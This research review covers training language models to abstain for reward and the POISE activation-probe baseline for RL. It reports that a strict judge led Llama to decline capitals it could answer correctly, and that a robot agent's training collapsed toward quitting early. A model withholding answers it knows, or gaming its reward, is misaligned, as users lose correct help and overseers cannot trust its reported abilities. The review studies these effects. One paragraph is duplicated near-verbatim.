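Equal scores don't show that the trained model uses the signal the probe found, because two rules can earn the same reward while abstaining on different questions. Yue and Vance compared their trained models with a sampling rule, which made the untrained model abstain equally often, on the questions where its 32 samples agreed least. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower on average than the sampling rule, but they abstained on different questions. The trained models declined 45 percent of the questions on which the untrained model had been confidently wrong, compared with 26 percent under the sampling rule. They also declined more of the questions on which the untrained model had been confidently right.

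More direct evidence comes from 122 runs that used language models as judges. A probe on the untrained model's activations predicted which new questions the trained model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.93. That probe was trained on the judges' verdicts, but a probe trained without them reached 0.90. Much of what determines a refusal is therefore present before training, though it might be information about the type of question rather than an estimate of success.

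The clearest evidence that training can create a new rule comes from capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama answered twelve training questions of this kind correctly, but a strict judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, Llama declined to name 98 percent of the 187 former-state capitals it had previously named correctly, but almost none of the present-day ones. Training hadn't erased the answers, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for about 94 percent of those it had declined to name.

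Llama's behavior followed the reward where reward and correctness conflict, the situation test 4 covers. If it had only learned to act on its existing chance of being right, it would have kept answering. The judge would have rejected 87 percent of Llama's right answers about former states. If the model knows only that a question is of this kind, answering is worth about 0.13 and abstaining 0.5, so the best policy is to refuse all such questions. This would explain why Llama refused even most of the capitals that the judge would have accepted. The explanation fits less well when the judge is more lenient. At a setting where the judge rejected only 30 percent of such answers, Llama still refused 42 percent.

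Training could produce these refusals by lowering an internal estimate of reward for such questions, or by linking "former state" directly to "I don't know" without an estimate in between. When the answer key is the grader, the reward usually agrees with the model's existing chance of success, which makes it even harder to tell whether training uses the old signal or builds a new rule with similar results.

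If a model compares its expected reward with the reward for abstaining, changing the reward for abstaining should change how often it abstains. Yue and Vance set that reward to 0.85, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being correct is above 85 percent. With the answer key as grader, Qwen still abstained on 38 percent of PopQA questions, and Llama's rate rose only from 10 to 15 percent. However, they did only one or two such runs per model, which also used a different form of the GRPO advantage.

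### How far this meets test 5

Abstention provides the best evidence so far on test 5. Steering along confidence directions has the expected effect on whether a model answers, and in Gemma 4 this works with vectors taken from before abstention was an option. This supports a causal role for confidence, but it doesn't yet show that the model uses an estimate of expected reward, because the same vectors might change how willing it is to commit to any answer.

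Combining steering with stated thresholds could separate these explanations. If a vector raises the model's estimated chance of success by 10 points, it should have the same effect as lowering the threshold T by 10 points. It should matter most when the model's confidence is close to T and very little when T is 0 or 100. A vector that only discourages abstaining would reduce abstention even at T = 100, where only certainty justifies an answer.

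The causal evidence also comes from models that weren't trained specifically to abstain for reward, and nobody has intervened on Yue and Vance's trained models in this way. An experimenter could remove the probe direction found in the untrained Qwen model from the activations of the model trained with the answer key. If training had taught the model to use that signal, its refusals should become much less related to its chance of being right, while its accuracy when "I don't know" is blocked should stay about the same. If the refusals didn't change, the trained model would be relying on something else.

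## Turning an activation probe into the training baseline

Under GRPO, no internal prediction of success can pass test 6, because the weight updates depend only on the grader's scores. Choi and colleagues' method, POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation), changes the training program to use such a prediction. It fits a small regression to the policy's activations throughout training and uses the regression's output as the baseline.

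GRPO needs many rollouts of each problem to estimate its baseline well, which leaves room for fewer problems in each update. PPO avoids this but has to train a second model as large as the policy. The motive for using a probe instead was that it needs only activations that the training program already computes.

### What the probe reads and predicts

The probe gets three kinds of input from each rollout. The prompt state is the average activation at one layer over the last few tokens of the prompt, and the reasoning state is the same average over the last few tokens of the reasoning. The third is entropy, which is near zero when the model is almost certain of its next token and grows as the probabilities spread out. For Qwen3-4B, the probe gets 5,123 numbers per rollout, three of which are entropies.

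The probe's target is the average reward of the other rollouts on the same prompt. POISE samples only two rollouts per prompt during training, so the target for one is the other's reward, 0 or 1. A single reward is a poor estimate of a problem's success rate, but a regression that minimizes squared error over thousands of rewards learns to predict their average.

Choi and colleagues argue that this target makes the probe estimate the prompt's value instead of verifying the rollout it reads. But verifying that rollout would also help the probe predict the results of other rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. If the probe detected only whether the rollout it read was correct, its output would still have a correlation of 0.8 with the problems' true success rates.

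In an early version of the work, the team tested each input alone on math problems with Qwen3-4B. The table compares the predictions with the average score over eight attempts.

| Input | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt state | 0.569 | 0.234 |
| Reasoning state | 0.821 | 0.132 |
| Entropy | 0.780 | 0.152 |
| Response length | 0.494 | 0.251 |
| Prompt state, reasoning state and entropy | 0.838 | 0.126 |

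Most of the accuracy therefore comes from reading a finished attempt, and the forecast from the question alone is much weaker. Entropy, which comes from the model's output probabilities rather than its hidden states, predicts nearly as well as the reasoning state. The probe also had the entropy figures in a later test of different layers, so the results of that test are hard to interpret. The correlation was between 0.807 and 0.834 at every layer tested, from 1 to 35.

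### Swapping baselines between two rollouts

A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if it doesn't depend on the response it is applied to, so POISE swaps the predictions. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the inputs from the two rollouts and g is the probe, the advantages are

A₁ = R₁ − g(φ₂), A₂ = R₂ − g(φ₁).

Suppose the probe predicts 0.65 from the first rollout and 0.55 from the second. Each rollout uses the other's prediction as its baseline, so the first has a baseline of 0.55 and the second has 0.65. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from a two-rollout group average (without GRPO's division by the standard deviation).

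| Result | POISE | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| First right, second wrong | +0.45, −0.65 | +0.50, −0.50 |
| Both right | +0.45, +0.35 | 0, 0 |
| Both wrong | −0.55, −0.65 | 0, 0 |

If the model's true success rate on this problem is 0.6, the two rollouts get the same reward 52 percent of the time, and subtracting the group average then leaves no learning signal.

RLOO uses the other rollout's actual reward as the baseline, so it also gives no learning signal when both rollouts get the same mark, and it is noisier when the marks differ. At a success rate of 0.6, the average squared advantage is 0.48 with RLOO, 0.24 with a perfect baseline, and about 0.26 with a probe that is typically off by 0.15.

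Using a rollout's own activations for its baseline would change what the model learns. The average gradient would be the gradient of R − g(φ), so training would favor responses that earn reward but get a low score from the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy did the reverse, using the probe's score as the reward. As a diagnostic, Choi and colleagues tried a baseline computed from the rollout's own activations, and it did worse than swapping.

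POISE computes the baselines for each batch first, then refits the probe on the new rollouts and a buffer of recent ones. Refitting first could leak some of each reward into its own baseline, because the probe learns to predict the first rollout's reward from the second rollout's activations, the same pairing that produces the first rollout's baseline. For the first 16 updates, while the buffer fills, POISE uses the RLOO baseline.

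### Gradient variance

Let B be the number of rollouts in an update and m the number per problem. Choi and colleagues show that the covariance of the gradient estimate is

Cov(ĝ) = (Σ_w + m·Σ_b) / B,

where Σ_w is the variation between attempts at the same problem and Σ_b is the variation between problems in their average gradient. POISE used 256 problems with two rollouts each, whereas its main competitor, DAPO, used 64 problems with eight. (DAPO is a version of GRPO that discards problems on which every attempt gets the same mark.) Both use 512 rollouts, but the second term is four times as large for DAPO. If Σ_b were a tenth of Σ_w, DAPO's gradient would have 50 percent more variance.

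To check the formula, the team compared one rollout per problem with eight, keeping the total number of rollouts the same. Both conditions used the same fixed baselines, computed from eight separate rollouts, so only the number of problems differed. Eight rollouts per problem gave higher variance at every update, and the gap was wider when the problems came from several domains. The team estimated the variance from running averages kept by the optimizer, using the same approximation in both conditions.

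This advantage comes from using fewer rollouts per problem, not from the activations themselves. The probe supplies a usable baseline when there are too few rollouts to average.

### Comparison with a separate critic

To test accuracy directly, Choi and colleagues trained a separate critic for each of four policies, from 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, on five sets of problems covering mathematics, code, tool use and instruction following. Each critic started as a copy of its policy and learned to predict the success rate from the prompt. The critic and the probe both had 4,096 training examples. The probe had a lower average error than the critic in 16 of the 20 comparisons and a higher correlation in 18.

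The probe used activations from a finished attempt, while the separate critic received only the question, so these results don't show that activations are a better source of value estimates. On math problems with Qwen3-4B, the critic's correlation was 0.676, compared with 0.870 for the full probe and 0.569 for a probe on the prompt state alone. The 0.569 comes from the ablation, where the full probe scored slightly lower than 0.870, so the comparison is inexact. The prompt-only probe had a slightly lower average error than the critic, though.

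Fine-tuning billions of weights on 4,096 examples is also difficult. On one set of coding problems, the Qwen3-4B critic had a correlation of only 0.056, which suggests that it had hardly learned the task. A critic trained instead on all the rollouts collected so far in a POISE run was slightly more accurate than the probe. The probe's real advantage is that a linear regression can come close to the accuracy of a model-sized critic with much less compute. Larger neural-network probes didn't improve the correlation.

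### Scores after training

POISE outscored both RLOO and DAPO when Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on a mixture of six domains. They also trained two models on instruction following alone, and the table gives average accuracy on two tests of that skill.

| Method | Rollouts per prompt | Qwen3-4B | Distilled R1, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 58.7% | 23.2% |
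| RLOO | 2 | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| DAPO | 8 | 60.8% | 35.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 62.3% | 36.9% |

The comparison with RLOO is more informative because both methods use two rollouts per prompt and differ only in the baseline. Replacing the other rollout's reward with the probe's prediction added 3.9 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.8 on the smaller model.

The first version of the work found no clear winner between POISE and DAPO on mathematics alone. Choi and colleagues report that, averaged over seven competitions, POISE scored 50.0 percent and DAPO 50.8 percent on Qwen3-4B, while on the distilled model POISE scored 30.3 percent and DAPO 29.6 percent. POISE took about a quarter less time, with 36 hours for Qwen3-4B compared with DAPO's 49. DAPO discards groups of attempts that all get the same mark, but it has to generate each whole group first.

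POISE's lead over PPO is also small. On Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 58.1 percent over 17 benchmarks and PPO averaged 57.2. On OLMo-3, the averages were 49.9 and 49.3. The whole lead on Qwen3-4B comes from two logic benchmarks, where POISE averaged 22.3 percent and PPO 13.5. Without those two, PPO would be ahead by 63.1 to 62.9. On OLMo-3, two science benchmarks account for the lead.

PPO might also have done better with a better critic or a different training recipe. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) compared a standard PPO critic's predictions with values measured by sampling continuations, and found the predictions widely scattered, especially at intermediate measured values. *Le Critique* (2026) says critic-free methods often perform better when the critic is poorly fitted. Li and colleagues attribute the instability of PPO critics in long reasoning to how PPO updates the policy, and find that the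 instability decreases when each update is small and low in variance. So the comparison shows that a low-compute probe can match one PPO setup, but leaves open whether it would match a well-trained critic.

 

*Le Critique* (2026) likewise describes critic-free methods as often performing better when the critic is poorly fitted. Li and colleagues attribute the instability of PPO critics in long reasoning to how PPO updates the policy, and find that the critics are more stable when each update is small and low in variance. So the comparison shows that a probe that needs little compute can match one PPO setup, but not that it would match a well-trained critic.

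### Values for individual steps

POISE gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't reward a useful step while penalizing a later mistake. Choi and colleagues leave token-level estimates to future work.

Hidden states can also be used to estimate the final reward of unfinished attempts. *Hista and Numca* (2026) introduces a method that finds states with similar last-layer activations and averages the final rewards of their rollouts, giving closer states more weight. It needs a large group of rollouts per prompt to find enough neighbors, a requirement that POISE is designed to avoid. Researchers can test any such estimate with the checks in *Privy to the Foil*. One tests whether the estimate identifies the most promising of several unfinished attempts at the same problem, and another compares changes in the estimate with changes in the value measured by sampling.

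In *CaPtain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) encountered a further problem with step-level estimates for a robot agent. The agent is a 4-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated arm by writing code, and it can make up to 60 requests per task. Some requests move the arm, but most are only for viewing the scene or checking a measurement. A linear probe on the agent's hidden state predicted how many requests it had made, explaining 69 percent of the variance. The request count alone predicted eventual success with an AUROC of 0.67, because successful episodes often continue long after the robot has solved the task.

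A critic that reads hidden states could therefore mistake elapsed time for progress, or for failure. Suppose the agent takes another photograph at request 20 and nothing in the scene changes. With one request fewer left, its chance of success might drop from 0.60 to 0.59, and an ordinary TD error would blame the photograph for the difference. Fan and colleagues avoid this by evaluating both states at the same request number t:

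δ_t = V(s_{t+1}, t) − V(s_t, t),

plus a small cost for some actions. Their critic also reads the simulator's record of the physical scene instead of the model's activations. In the example, δ_t is zero because the scene is the same.

Requests only to look at the scene made up 59 percent of all requests. They received 0.95 percent of the one-step credit with this formula and 19.6 percent with the ordinary difference. In a shorter training run with the ordinary difference, the robot completed the task and declared it finished in 55.8 percent of episodes, compared with 66.2 percent with this formula.

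A more accurate critic can be worse at assigning credit. When Fan and colleagues gave the critic counts of the agent's own actions, its AUROC for ranking attempts from the same starting point, before the robot had grasped anything, rose from 0.773 to 0.862. But the counts also indicated how much time had passed, and the critic penalized observation-only requests for the time they took.

The hidden states also contained information about real progress. A probe detected whether the robot was holding the target, with an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.82 for a prediction from the task and the request number. Fan and colleagues also tried a value estimate read from the policy's hidden state, but performance in that run collapsed until the agent solved none of the 240 test episodes. They attribute the collapse to an advantage formula that ignored action costs and made quitting early the least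 penalized way to fail. A run with no critic drifted the same way, so the collapse is weak evidence against reading value from hidden states.

POISE's baseline is less vulnerable to this problem because POISE never subtracts one step's estimate from the next. But the problem does affect test 3, where a probe score that rises through successful attempts could reflect the number of tokens written. An experimenter should therefore compare attempts at the same length, as Kirin did.

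### Following a changing policy

Test 2 requires a prediction to track the current policy's chance of success. In the six-domain run with Qwen3-4B, the average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 in the first 100 updates, while the probe's average error stayed between 0.28 and 0.33. This error is larger than the 0.126 in the ablation, but the target is noisier when it comes from fewer rollouts. With two rollouts and a true success rate of 0.6, even a perfect prediction would differ from the rollouts' mean reward by 0.29 on average. In the earlier mathematics runs, subtracting the baseline removed about 30 percent of the reward variance, so the probe remained useful as the policy changed.

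POISE as a whole therefore meets test 2, because it estimates the current policy's success rate and keeps up as that rate changes. However, it keeps up by refitting the probe with the latest labels after every update. In the six-domain runs, it also keeps separate probes for mathematics, code and everything else. By contrast, the average score of Yeung and Ramaswamy's fixed probe didn't rise when the success rate nearly doubled.

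An experimenter could test how much the policy's own activations contribute by running the same rollouts through a frozen copy of the starting model and refitting a second probe on those activations just as often. If the second probe were equally accurate, the text and the new marks would be enough to explain the tracking. If it became less accurate than the first as training went on, the current policy's activations would contain information about its own chances that the starting model's activations lack.

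POISE passes test 6 because the probe's estimates enter the advantages and so affect every weight update after the first 16. The probe is a critic by the looser definition but not by Sutton and Barto's stricter one, because it learns from final rewards rather than from its own later estimates.

However, a separate regression outside the language model predicts the reward from the policy's activations, and the training program subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. The policy never receives this prediction. The probe's errors don't train the policy's layers either, unlike the errors of a PPO critic that shares layers with the policy.

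A better estimate helps the policy learn, but only to a limited extent. In a separate set of mathematics runs, Qwen3-4B averaged 25.8 percent before training, 46.3 percent after training with a baseline from entropy alone, and 50.1 percent after training with one from the full probe. The rewards still determine what the model learns to do, but the better baseline helps it learn more from the same number of rollouts.
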